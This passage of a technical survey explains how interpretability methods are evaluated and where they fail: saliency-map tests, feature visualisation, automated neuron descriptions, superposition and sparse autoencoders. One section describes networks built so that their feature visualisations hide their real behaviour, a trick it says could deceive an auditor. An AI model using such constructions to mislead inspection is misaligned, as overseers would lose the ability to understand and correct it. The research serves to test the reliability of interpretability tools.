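Another approach is to remove the pixels that a map ranks highest and measure how far the class probability falls. Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the two usual measures, deletion and insertion, in *RISE* (2018). The deletion score is the area under the curve of class probability against the fraction of pixels removed, with the highest-ranked pixels removed first. A smaller area is better. If the probability starts at 1 and falls to 0.2, 0.1, 0 and 0 as each quarter of the picture is removed, the area is 0.2. With a worse ordering, the probability might fall to 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0, for an area of about 0.63. Insertion starts from an empty picture and adds the highest-ranked pixels first, so a larger area is better.

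Both measures run the network on pictures unlike any it trained on. A photograph with parts blacked out may lose its label because the network wasn't trained on such pictures, not because of what was covered. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) therefore prefers deletion, whose early steps stay close to the real photograph, while insertion begins with a black one. Sharper maps also score better on deletion, and coarser ones on insertion.

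Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy, remove-and-retrain (ROAR), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). They remove the pixels a saliency method ranks highest from every picture in the dataset, train a new network on the altered pictures, and measure its accuracy. They repeat the training five times for each method and each amount removed. Because the new network has trained on pictures with missing pixels, any loss of accuracy should come from the lost information rather than from unfamiliar input.

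Several popular methods did poorly, and some did about as well as a random ordering. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran the test on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With orderings from integrated gradients, guided backpropagation or DeepSHAP (a fast approximation to Shapley values), accuracy didn't fall until 70% of the pixels were gone. Grad-CAM did much better. Part of its advantage may be that its maps are smooth, because another method did as well once the researchers smoothed that method's maps. Removing a solid patch can hide a whole object, whereas scattered missing pixels leave neighbours that still show what was there.

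Retraining also changes what the test measures. In the wolf detector's training pictures, again, each picture has either snow or a collar, but never both. The detector uses only snow, so a correct map marks only snow. But if someone removes the snow from all the pictures and retrains, the new network can learn to use the collar, and its accuracy stays at 100%. A correct map would then fail the test. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that with fully redundant inputs, accuracy may not drop until all of them are gone. ROAR measures how much information about the label only the marked pixels held, whereas deletion measures how one particular network reacts to damaged pictures. Researchers still use both, and *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) describes the choice of metric as contentious.

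### A shift that changes only the map

In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) added a constant to the input data that did not affect the model, and found that the attributions from many methods changed anyway. They propose a requirement called input invariance, under which a method should respond to such a transformation only as much as the model does.

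The two-pixel ball detector, y = w − b, shows how a saliency map can change when the network's output doesn't. If we subtract 1 from every brightness, white becomes 0 and black becomes −1, but a black ball on white still scores 0 − (−1) = 1. With a baseline of zeros, however, integrated gradients moves the whole score from the background to the ball, because zero used to mean black and now means white. The plain gradient stays the same. Defining the baseline by what it depicts, such as a black image, and shifting it along with the data avoids the problem.

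### The impossibility theorem

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked what people can infer from an attribution about how a model would respond if its input changed. For example, a loan applicant may want to know whether a higher income would help, and a hospital whether a watermark on its X-rays affects the diagnosis.

The theorem covers methods that are complete, in the sense already described, and linear. Linearity here means only that if a model adds up separate functions, one for each input, then each input's attribution is what it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP satisfy both conditions.

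There are two further assumptions. First, the baseline must lie at least partly outside the range of changes the user is asking about, as a black image usually does. Second, the class of possible models must include models that behave in any chosen way near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Reasonably large ReLU networks meet this second condition.

With one input, completeness fixes the input's share at f(x) − f(baseline), whatever the function does elsewhere. Take a picture with s = 2 units of snow, a baseline of 0, and two detectors. Detector A has the score y = s/2. Detector B has y = 2s up to s = 1 and y = 3 − s after that. Both score 0 without snow and 1 at s = 2, so both give snow a share of 1. But a little more snow raises A's score and lowers B's, and a user can't tell from the attribution which detector they have. Conversely, changing a detector's function only near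 the baseline changes snow's share but not the detector's behaviour around the picture.

Linearity extends the argument to many input features, because the function of each feature can be changed separately. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any behaviour near a given input and any attribution value, some model in the class has both.

They state the conclusion in the language of statistical tests. A user looks at the attribution and decides between two hypotheses, for example that the score rises with income or that it falls. Specificity is the chance of correctly keeping the first hypothesis, and sensitivity is the chance of correctly rejecting it, each taken for the worst model in the class. For any rule the user might adopt,

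specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A coin toss achieves equality, with 0.5 for each. So a positive share doesn't imply that increasing the input raises the output, and a share of zero doesn't imply that the input has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that made the second inference, reading Shapley values near zero as a sign that an eligibility rule made no difference to survival.

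The theorem describes the worst case, so attribution methods might work better on real networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten trained networks for each. They varied one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether attributions predicted the change in the network's output. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did on images. The image experiments only tested single pixels, and most people don't use heat maps to learn about single pixels, but the theorem also extends to groups of inputs.

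The theorem is narrower than Sarpong and Commey's description of it, which is that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable conditions at once. It does not apply to the plain gradient, which Bilodeau and colleagues prove does reveal whether an output is sensitive to a small enough change. It also does not apply to linear models, or when the user knows enough about the training or the data to rule out the models that cause the problem.

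The theorem also doesn't prevent anyone from changing the input and running the model again. If a model's output can't change faster than its input, and the goal is to detect output changes above 1% when one pixel varies by 5%, the paper's formula gives a sensitivity of 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%, after five runs. Reaching the same sensitivity for ten pixels varied together takes about 20,000 runs, and the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

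### A watermark that only some networks relied on

In a well-known success for saliency maps, layer-wise relevance propagation showed a classifier of horses and cars responding to a photographer's watermark, which turned out to be more common in one class. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested in *Feature salience* whether such a map shows that a network has learned to rely on the watermark.

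Researchers made three versions of a dataset with 4,800 cats and 4,800 dogs. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it helped predict the class. In the second it appeared on half of each, and in the third on none. They trained 25 convolutional networks on each version and measured performance as the chance that a random dog picture gets a higher "dog" score than a random cat picture. Networks trained with the predictive watermark scored 0.92 on similar pictures but only 0.79 on pictures where the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. Networks trained on the second version scored 0.89 on both. The first group had clearly learned to use the watermark as a shortcut, and the second had not.

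The maps barely reflected this difference. For five methods, including integrated gradients and two versions of relevance propagation, Clark and colleagues divided the average attribution inside the watermark area by the average over the whole picture. The ratio was about 1 for pictures without a watermark and about 2 for pictures with one, whichever version the network had trained on. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained 45–67% of the variation in this ratio, while whether the watermark had been predictive or evenly spread in training explained only 2–3%. The maps gave the watermark the most importance for networks trained without any watermarks, and an edge filter, which uses no network, produced a similar pattern.

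The team then reversed the colour code, so that dark pixels had high values and bright ones low, and trained again. Performance was about the same, but the bright watermark now lowered the ratio for relevance propagation's ε version and for GradientSHAP, a gradient-based approximation to Shapley values. As with the ball detector, the map depended on which numbers stood for which colours. In a second study, of 30,000 animal and vehicle photographs, four of the five methods gave lightness more importance in brighter pictures than in darker ones, again largely regardless of training.

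These results undermine the step from "the map marks the watermark" to "the network learned to use it as evidence", but they don't quite show that the maps are unfaithful. A network that has never seen a watermark can still react to one, and the third group's performance did fall from 0.90 to 0.87 when half the pictures had the mark. A network trained with the even watermark may also process it in order to discount it. Clark and colleagues used one type of network with default settings, and they tested neither Grad-CAM nor plain gradients. They also discarded the sign of the attributions, even though Adebayo and colleagues had found that the signs in integrated gradients did depend on the weights.

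### Breast scans and the choice of fill

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, examined the tests themselves. They trained a transformer to sort breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant, and compared seven saliency methods by deletion on 116 test scans. They handled the deleted patches in several ways. "Black" replaced them with a value lower than any in the test scans, while attention masking excluded them from the transformer's calculation, so they needed no replacement value. The table gives the area under the deletion curve for four of the methods and for a random ordering, where lower is better.

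| Ordering | Black | Scan's lowest intensity | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With a black fill, no method is clearly better than a random ordering, so a researcher who tried only this fill might conclude that all the methods are worthless. Poolpol and colleagues attribute this result to the unnatural inputs. With attention masking, the same maps do much better than random. The top-ranked method also varies with the fill, but the top two differ by less than the measurement uncertainty.

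They also tested how much of Grad-CAM's advantage comes from being told which class to explain. Grad-CAM produces a separate map for each class, while attention rollout produces one map for all classes. When they averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes, its score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, which is worse than attention rollout's 0.413. The network was right on only 57% of the scans, and the study covers one task and one architecture, so the ranking may not hold for other systems.

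### The right object and the wrong reason

For a scan with a malignant lesion, Poolpol and colleagues found that all the class-specific maps highlighted the lesion, although their deletion scores differed considerably. A map can highlight the right object even if the network didn't use it, because objects tend to have strong edges and large activations. For the classifier that relies on fingers to identify fish, a test that compares maps with the fish's outline would favor an unfaithful map of the fish over a faithful map of the fingers. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports location scores separately from deletion and insertion scores.

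The faithfulness of saliency maps also varies with how the network was trained. Arrighi, Belloni and colleagues (2026), in *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning*, compared networks trained in the usual way with networks trained to represent pictures of the same class similarly. Grad-CAM-type maps tended to score higher on faithfulness for the second group.

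### Uses that survive

The plain gradient still reliably shows how a network's output responds to very small changes in its input. Integrated gradients and Shapley values divide the difference in output between an example and a stated baseline among the inputs, which can be informative for a nearly linear model of tabular data with a dozen meaningful inputs. Scrambling the network's weights and checking whether the map changes is an easy way to reject a method for a given purpose. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues found that maps built by decomposing activations, without gradients, barely change when the final classifier is random, so these maps can't explain why a network chose one class over another.

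Before relying on a method, a researcher can also test it on a task with a planted answer, as Yona and Greenfeld did with the espresso and the baboon. Clark and colleagues warn that the planted signal should not stand out visually, or the test will make any method that highlights conspicuous things look better than it is.

A map can also suggest what to test next. In the watermark study, the maps could not distinguish the networks that relied on the watermark from those that didn't, but testing the networks on pictures with the watermark redistributed easily could. Someone has to suspect the watermark before running that test, and a bright patch in the corner of a heat map is a reasonable ground for doing so. None of these studies measured how often people given such maps find the fault.

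## What does a single neuron respond to?

A saliency map covers one picture at a time. To learn something more general about a network, researchers can find out which inputs make a single neuron respond. Neuroscientists study brain cells this way, by looking for a cell's "preferred stimuli" (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019, *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*). Feature visualisation computes such a stimulus for a neuron in an artificial network, using the gradient, which shows how to change any input to raise the neuron's activation.

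### Climbing the gradient

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, keep the trained network's weights θ fixed and search for the input

x* = arg max h(θ, x), over all x with ‖x‖ = ρ.

Here h is the activation of the chosen neuron, and ‖x‖ is the overall size of the input (the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values). The search goes as follows:

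1. Fill a picture with random pixel values between 0 and 1.
2. Compute the gradient of the neuron's activation with respect to every pixel.
3. Move all the pixels a small step in the direction of the gradient.
4. Rescale the picture to size ρ, the average size of pictures in the dataset.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the activation hardly rises any more.

Without the rescaling, increasing the pixel values could raise the activation indefinitely. For a single weighted sum, like the cat score of the four-pixel classifier, the highest-scoring input of a fixed size is proportional to the weights. The fourth pixel, with a weight of 2.0, gets 20 times the value of the third, with a weight of 0.1. The second pixel gets a negative value, which no real picture has. Erhan and colleagues allow negative values because restricting the pixels to the normal range gave worse results on handwritten digits.

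In deeper layers, gradient ascent could end at a different local maximum from each starting point. Erhan and colleagues tried nine random starts per neuron, on small networks trained on digits or on 12-by-12-pixel patches of photographs. To their surprise, most starts led to roughly the same pattern.

### How much the constraints shape the picture

Limiting the size of the input isn't enough on larger image classifiers. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) studied GoogLeNet, a convolutional network also called InceptionV1. When they optimized the input without further constraints, they got pictures full of noise and fine repeating patterns, to which the neuron still responded strongly. They relate these patterns to adversarial examples, inputs that exploit a network's quirks to produce a wrong answer. They don't fully understand where the patterns come from, but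 part of the cause seems to be layers that skip or pool positions, which create checkerboard patterns in the gradient.

Researchers have tried three main kinds of constraint. One is to blur the picture at each step or penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, which suppresses noise but also suppresses real edges. Another is to shift, rotate and resize the picture at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up. The third is to search only among pictures that a separate model of real images can generate. This gives the most photorealistic results but makes it hard to know which details came from the neuron and which from the image model.

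Olah and colleagues made most of the pictures in their article using 2,560 optimization steps, with random shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to 5 degrees and size changes of up to 5%. They also represented the picture in different coordinates, which slowed the growth of fine detail. They could not tell whether this only speeds up the optimization or also leads to different pictures.

With these constraints, the pictures become legible. Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes a progression in GoogLeNet from edges to textures, patterns and parts of objects. But researchers chose the constraints to make pictures legible, so legibility is weak evidence that a picture shows what the neuron responds to. The settings also don't always work on other networks. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) reports that existing methods often give unrecognisable, repetitive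 pictures, and proposes a replacement.

A single picture may also show only part of what excites a neuron. One of Olah and colleagues' pictures had eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. When they generated several pictures at once and optimized them to differ from one another, some had no eyes, and fur texture seemed a better description. Real photographs broadly supported this, including one of a spoon with a fur-like colour and texture. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, 2016) gives the example of a "grocery store" neuron, which has to respond both to rows of produce and to a shopfront. Earlier methods drew a jumble of the two. Another GoogLeNet neuron responded to cats, foxes and car bodies, which makes it polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several seemingly unrelated things.

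### Real inputs and the wolf detector

A simpler method is to run a dataset through the network and keep the inputs that activate the neuron most. These examples are real, and there can be many of them. But things in real pictures often occur together, so the examples may not show which of them the neuron responds to. Olah and colleagues argue that optimisation separates what causes a response from what merely accompanies it.

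The wolf detector shows the difference. Its training pictures contain either snow or a collar but never both. The pictures that most excite h1 = max(0, 1 − s) all show collared animals, so a researcher might well name h1 the collar unit, even though it depends only on snow. Feature visualisation avoids this mistake. From a random start at s = 0.6 and c = 0.3, the gradient is −1 for snow and 0 for the collar, so gradient ascent removes the snow and leaves the collar at 0.3. From a start at s = 1.5, the gradient is zero and the input doesn't change. This is one reason to maximise the sum before the max(0, x) step, here 1 − s, as Erhan and colleagues did.

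Either way, the favourite input of h1 is a picture without snow, so a researcher looking for the unit through which snow raises the wolf score could easily overlook h1. Snow raises the score by switching h1 off, because the output subtracts h1. The favourite input of h2 is a clear picture of a collar, but h2 has no effect on the output because its weight is zero. A favourite input shows what activates a neuron, but not how later layers use that activation. For h1, it would also help to look at the inputs that activate it least, since they all contain snow.

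### Scoring neurons against labelled concepts

Someone still has to decide what the pictures have in common. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automate this step with photographs in which people have already labelled objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, mostly pixel by pixel. They treat each feature map of a convolutional network as one unit. For unit k, they find the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of positions in the whole dataset, and mark the regions M_k where it exceeds that level. They then compare these regions with the regions L_c that carry the label c:

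IoU = (area in both M_k and L_c) / (area in M_k or L_c or both),

with both areas summed over the dataset. A score above 0.04 makes the unit a detector for the concept, and if several concepts pass, the unit takes the name of the highest.

This threshold is low. If a unit marks 1,000 pixels, lamps cover 1,000 pixels, and 80 pixels are in both sets, the score is 80/1,920, or about 0.042. The unit then counts as a lamp detector even though 92% of the pixels it marks aren't lamp. Bau and colleagues report that changing the threshold changes the number of detectors but not how networks rank. The counts are therefore more useful for comparing networks than for describing any one unit.

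They also asked people whether the automatic labels for units in AlexNet, a network that here classified scenes, fitted the image patches that activated each unit most. Raters accepted 71% of the labels in the last convolutional layer but only 37% in the first, compared with 91% and 82% for labels written by people. These percentages leave out units that people couldn't interpret consistently, which were about a quarter of the last layer. The method can't find a concept that nobody labelled in the dataset.

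In another experiment, the team replaced the 256 units of that last layer with random mixtures of them. The mixing was a rotation, which loses no information, and a matching change to the next layer would leave the network's answers unchanged. The number of distinct concepts with a detector still fell by 80%, so individual units in this network match human concepts much more often than arbitrary directions do. Olah and colleagues had a similar experience with GoogLeNet, though random directions often looked interpretable to them too.

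### Descriptions written by a language model

In a language model, the inputs that activate a neuron are pieces of text, which another language model can describe. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to do this for the neurons of GPT-2. GPT-4 receives passages with the neuron's activation on each token and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to. A second step predicts the activations from the description, and the description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

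The team acknowledged in its announcement, which AI Singapore republished in 2024, that the vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly and that GPT-4 did worse than people. Scores improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its descriptions after seeing the neuron's activations on them. More capable models also wrote higher-scoring descriptions, so today's models would presumably do better.

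A better writer of descriptions doesn't fix the scoring, however. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) audited 300 neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8, from the top 0.6% of the roughly 300,000 that Bills and colleagues had described. They wrote test sentences containing things each description covers, and separately collected text that activated the neurons. The neurons responded to 64% of the things their descriptions covered, and the descriptions covered only 50% of the things the neurons responded to. One "days of the week" neuron responded to "Wednesday" in a test sentence but not to "Thursday". Within this group, higher-scoring descriptions were not more accurate.

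The score came from ten passages per neuron, five with its strongest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". If one passage in a thousand mentions 2001, the chance that at least one of the five random passages does is about 0.5%. The description will therefore almost always get a perfect score, although it is wrong about one of the two years.

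Huang and colleagues also checked whether the model uses these neurons as their descriptions suggest. For a "years" neuron, they gave the model a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is", replaced the neuron's activation with its value for a different year, and looked for a matching change in the answer. They found no evidence that the model used the neurons this way. As they note, this may be partly because one neuron is too small a part of the model to represent a concept alone.

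Later work has automated more of the process. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) measures how clear a unit's top examples are and how many distinct meanings they contain, and compares both measures with human judgements. Barez and colleagues list automated interpretability as one of six current research orientations and propose guardrails for it.

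Researchers still name features by looking at the inputs that activate them most, sometimes with a causal test as well. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) inspected the 50 image patches that most activated each feature of an aircraft classifier. One feature responded mainly to rear landing gear and sometimes to the engine region, and only on Boeing 737s. The patches alone couldn't show whether such features affected the classifier's scores, so Sharma suppressed eight of them to test this.

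### Can people predict a neuron from its pictures?

If a picture explains a neuron, it should help people predict the neuron's response to new inputs. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this on GoogLeNet in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). Participants saw nine images that strongly excite a unit and nine that excite it least, and chose which of two new photographs would excite it more. Guessing would give 50%. With synthetic images made by Olah and colleagues' method, participants were right 82% of the time. With real photographs, which the researchers had included only as a baseline, they were right 92% of the time and answered faster.

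The first experiment had only ten participants, but a second with 23 found an even larger gap, 72% against 91%. With a single image as a guide, accuracy fell to 64% for synthetic images and 73% for photographs. Experts did no better than lay people, and units researchers had picked for their clear pictures were not significantly easier than random ones. Photographs may have an unfair advantage because the test images are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues answer that people want to understand how networks handle natural images, and I think that's the right standard here.

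In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested the argument that synthetic pictures isolate causes, which the previous experiment hadn't done. They took a photograph that strongly excites a unit and made two copies, each with a different region hidden by a square of grey-brown or a similar average colour. One square lowered the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to pick the copy that still excited the unit more.

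| Guide images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Synthetic | 67% |
| Real photographs, alone or mixed with synthetic images, or partly blurred | 66–67% |

The table draws on answers from 250 paid participants, who had to pass attention checks. Two of the researchers did only slightly better on the same task. Choosing the copy in which the main object is less hidden gives 63% correct answers. Synthetic pictures therefore helped a little, but no more than photographs, and their supposed advantage in showing causes didn't appear.

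*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested whether larger networks are easier to interpret, as they might be if they devote more neurons to separate features. It repeated the task of choosing between two photographs on 767 units from nine networks, and collected over 130,000 responses. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to one with 89 million, and their training sets from about a million images to 400 million. None was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the newest designs were somewhat harder. Photographs helped people more than synthetic pictures did on every network where the paper compared them. The largest network is small by current standards, so the result is evidence against an automatic benefit from scale only across this roughly thirteenfold range of sizes.

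### Pictures that take another route

A synthetic picture can mislead even when it is perfectly clear. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks whose feature visualisations have nothing to do with their normal behaviour. Suppose unit F responds to feathers and unit D to doughnuts. The team added a small classifier E that outputs 1 for natural images and 0 for synthetic ones, and connected the units so that, in effect,

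B = max(0, D − kE), C = max(0, F − k(1 − E)), A = B + C,

where k is a very large number. On a photograph, E is 1, B is zero, and A responds to feathers. During feature visualisation, E is 0, C is zero, and the climb produces a doughnut. This works because the search starts from noise and never passes through anything that resembles a photograph. With such circuits across the last layer of GoogLeNet, the team could make the visualisations show anything, including the Mona Lisa, while accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

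A second construction needs no classifier. Synthetic pictures usually excite a neuron far more than any photograph does, so Geirhos and colleagues added units that stay inactive until activation exceeds the natural range. The synthetic pictures for all 512 units in one layer of another network then looked nearly the same, and the network's accuracy didn't change. A company could in principle use such tricks to hide something from an auditor, although the researchers present them mainly as proof that the pictures can fail to match the network's behaviour.

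They then looked for a similar separation in an unaltered GoogLeNet. They generated pictures for the class units in its last layer, where it is known what each unit should respond to, and compared the activations these pictures caused in earlier layers with those caused by photographs. They scaled similarity so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. Through the first two thirds of the network, the synthetic pictures scored near 0. In those layers, the activations for photographs of cats were about as similar to those for synthetic cats as to those for photographs of aeroplanes or pizza. Similarity rose only in the last third.

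Differences in the earliest layers would be harmless, since a picture can show a cat without a photograph's fine texture. Differences in the middle layers are more of a problem, because researchers had used the same kind of picture to identify object parts in those layers. The test covers one network and one visualisation method, but it gives a good reason not to assume that a synthetic picture excites a neuron the way a photograph does.

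### From the favourite input to ordinary ones

Even an accurate picture of what activates a neuron most strongly doesn't explain most of its behaviour. In their 2023 study, Zimmermann and colleagues used slightly less extreme test photographs for two networks, taken from around the 99th percentile of a unit's activations instead of the very top, and kept the guide images the same. Accuracy dropped sharply when the guides were photographs, and fell close to chance when they were synthetic images. Units that had been easy to predict at the extremes were no longer reliably easy to predict. The activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate cluster at the top, so the harder photographs probably didn't involve a different kind of response.

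Geirhos and colleagues prove a general limit. Take two units that each receive two pixels with values from 0 to 1:

A = 0.9 x1 + 0.1 x2 and B = 0.1 x1 + 0.9 x2.

A and B both reach their maximum of 1 when both pixels are white and their minimum of 0 when both are black, so their visualisations are identical. But for a picture with only the first pixel white, A is 0.9 and B is 0.1. The team shows that, for neural networks in general, knowing the maximum, the minimum and the inputs that produce them can't guarantee a better prediction than always guessing the midpoint. It can't even guarantee a correct answer about whether the response to a new input is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Among the kinds of function they consider, full guarantees exist only for constants and for straight-line functions of a single input.

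The two-pixel example depends on how one limits the search. If the input has a fixed size, as in Erhan and colleagues' version, the best input is proportional to the weights, and the two units give different pictures. This doesn't solve the problem for deep networks, whose responses can vary in any way between the extremes. The theorem is also only about guarantees. The 82% in Borowski and colleagues' experiment shows that the pictures do carry information on a real network, at least about other extreme inputs.

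A neuron's most activating input suggests a property to test on ordinary photographs, but it doesn't show how strongly the neuron responds to a moderate amount of that property, or what else activates it. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to explore a network but not to confirm a hypothesis about it, and always combining it with other methods, such as real examples. Those examples can come from the whole range of a neuron's activations, including the middle, where most photographs fall.

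## Is a concept held in one neuron or spread over many?

One neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet) responds strongly to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues made it the standard example of a polysemantic neuron in *Zoom In* (2020). A high activation doesn't show which of the two is in the picture. The network can still tell cats from cars, so the distinction must also depend on other neurons. In the same network, the team found a car feature that seemed to spread in the next layer over several neurons that otherwise detected dogs.

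Most researchers came to accept superposition as the explanation. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) says roughly that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap a little. A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, but a space with hundreds of dimensions has room for a vast number of nearly perpendicular ones. The overlap causes interference, because one active feature makes others look slightly active too. This does little harm if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs.

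### Three features in two numbers

Suppose a network has to keep track of three features, cat, car and dog, but has only two numbers to store them in. It can give each feature an arrow of length 1 in a plane, with 120 degrees between any two:

cat = (1, 0), car = (−0.5, 0.87), dog = (−0.5, −0.87).

The network stores a picture's contents by adding up the vectors of the features present. It reads a feature back by multiplying the stored numbers by that feature's vector, entry by entry, and summing the results.

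A picture with only a cat is stored as (1, 0). The readouts are 1 for cat and −0.5 for both car and dog, and a threshold at zero, max(0, x), corrects the two negative readouts to 0. A picture with a cat and a car is stored as (0.5, 0.87). Cat and car now read 0.5 each and dog reads −1, so after the threshold only cat and car remain, at half strength. If all three are present, the arrows cancel and every readout is 0. The first stored number changes whenever any of the three features appears, so a researcher who studied it alone would call it polysemantic.

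The network could instead store cat and car exactly and drop dog. Which arrangement has the lower error depends on how often the features occur. If each is present with probability p, independently of the others, the average squared error of the triangle is 1.5p² + 1.5p³. If the network drops dog and always guesses p for it, the error is p(1 − p). At p = 0.1 the triangle has a much lower error, 0.017 against 0.09. The two errors are equal at p = 1/3, and at p = 0.5 the triangle has the higher error, 0.56 against 0.25.

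Elhage and colleagues showed that training finds such arrangements without anyone building them in. Their toy model compresses a list of features x into fewer numbers, h = Wx, and tries to recover the list as

x′ = max(0, WᵀWx + b).

Training minimises Σ I_i (x_i − x′_i)², where I_i is the importance of feature i. Each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. With 20 features and five hidden numbers, a version without the max(0, x) step always stored the five most important features and ignored the rest. The version with that step did the same when features were dense. As features became sparser, it stored more than five, first in pairs pointing in opposite directions, then in more complicated shapes. The team also trained small networks that computed absolute values while their features overlapped.

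These experiments prove that superposition can arise in a trained network, but not that it explains the cat and car neuron. Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

### Sparse autoencoders

If features overlap, researchers have to recover the directions before they can study them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that attempts this. It takes the activations h of one layer and rewrites them as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

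1. The encoder computes how strongly each entry is present: f = max(0, W_e h + b_e).
2. The decoder adds up the entries in those proportions: ĥ = W_d f + b_d. Each column of W_d is one dictionary entry, a candidate feature direction.
3. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ f_i.

The first term of the loss penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many entries, or using them strongly. Researchers name the entries only after training, usually from the texts that activate them most, so the naming problems described for neurons apply here too.

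The sparsity penalty also shrinks the entries that remain active. If an entry's true strength is 1, the loss (1 − f)² + λf is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2, so with a penalty weight of λ = 0.2 the entry comes out at 0.9. Later designs avoid this shrinkage by keeping a fixed number of the strongest entries, or only those above a learned threshold.

The penalty also has a second side effect, harder to remove, which is that it can favour dictionary entries for features the network doesn't have. In the plane, the dictionary we want contains the three arrows and represents (0.5, 0.87) as one cat plus one car, at a penalty of 2λ. A dictionary with a fourth entry pointing at (0.5, 0.87) could represent the same point as one "cat with car", at a penalty of λ. If cats and cars often appear together, training will favour the fourth entry, even though the network has no such feature.

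### Dictionaries for real language models

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. One SAE learned 4,096 features, including some for Arabic script and DNA sequences. A rater scored neurons and features out of 14 on how well an explanation fitted them. The median feature scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0 because the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

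A year later, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied the method to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with dictionaries of up to 34 million entries. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs. When they held it at ten times its highest normal activation, the model described itself as the bridge. This is causal evidence that the feature affects what the model writes, although the test used a stronger activation than ordinary text produces.

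The dictionaries were also incomplete. Claude could list all the boroughs of London, but the team found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. Roughly two thirds of that dictionary's entries never activated on a large sample of text.

An SAE's incompleteness also shows when researchers replace a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and run the rest of the model. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues did this for GPT-4 with a dictionary of 16 million entries in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). The model then predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of the computing power. Bushnaq (2024) wrote in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting one SAE usually makes a model perform like one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the original computing power. Studying how features interact requires SAEs in several layers at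 once, which could degrade the model further.

Researchers often reported a measure that makes SAEs look better, the share of loss recovered. Suppose a model's prediction loss is 2.0, rises to 12 when the layer's activations are set to zero, and is 2.3 with the SAE. The SAE then recovers 97% of the loss. But zeroing a layer damages the model so badly that almost any SAE scores well by comparison. Gao, replying to Bushnaq, agreed that the comparison gives misleadingly large numbers.

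### Splitting, absorption and unstable dictionaries

The features an SAE finds depend on the size of its dictionary. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, a small dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. A larger dictionary had three, including one mainly for digits and one for encoded ordinary text. Because of this effect, called feature splitting, the researcher's choice of dictionary size partly determines what counts as a single concept. The splitting may be harmless by itself, since a larger dictionary can describe the same thing in more detail.

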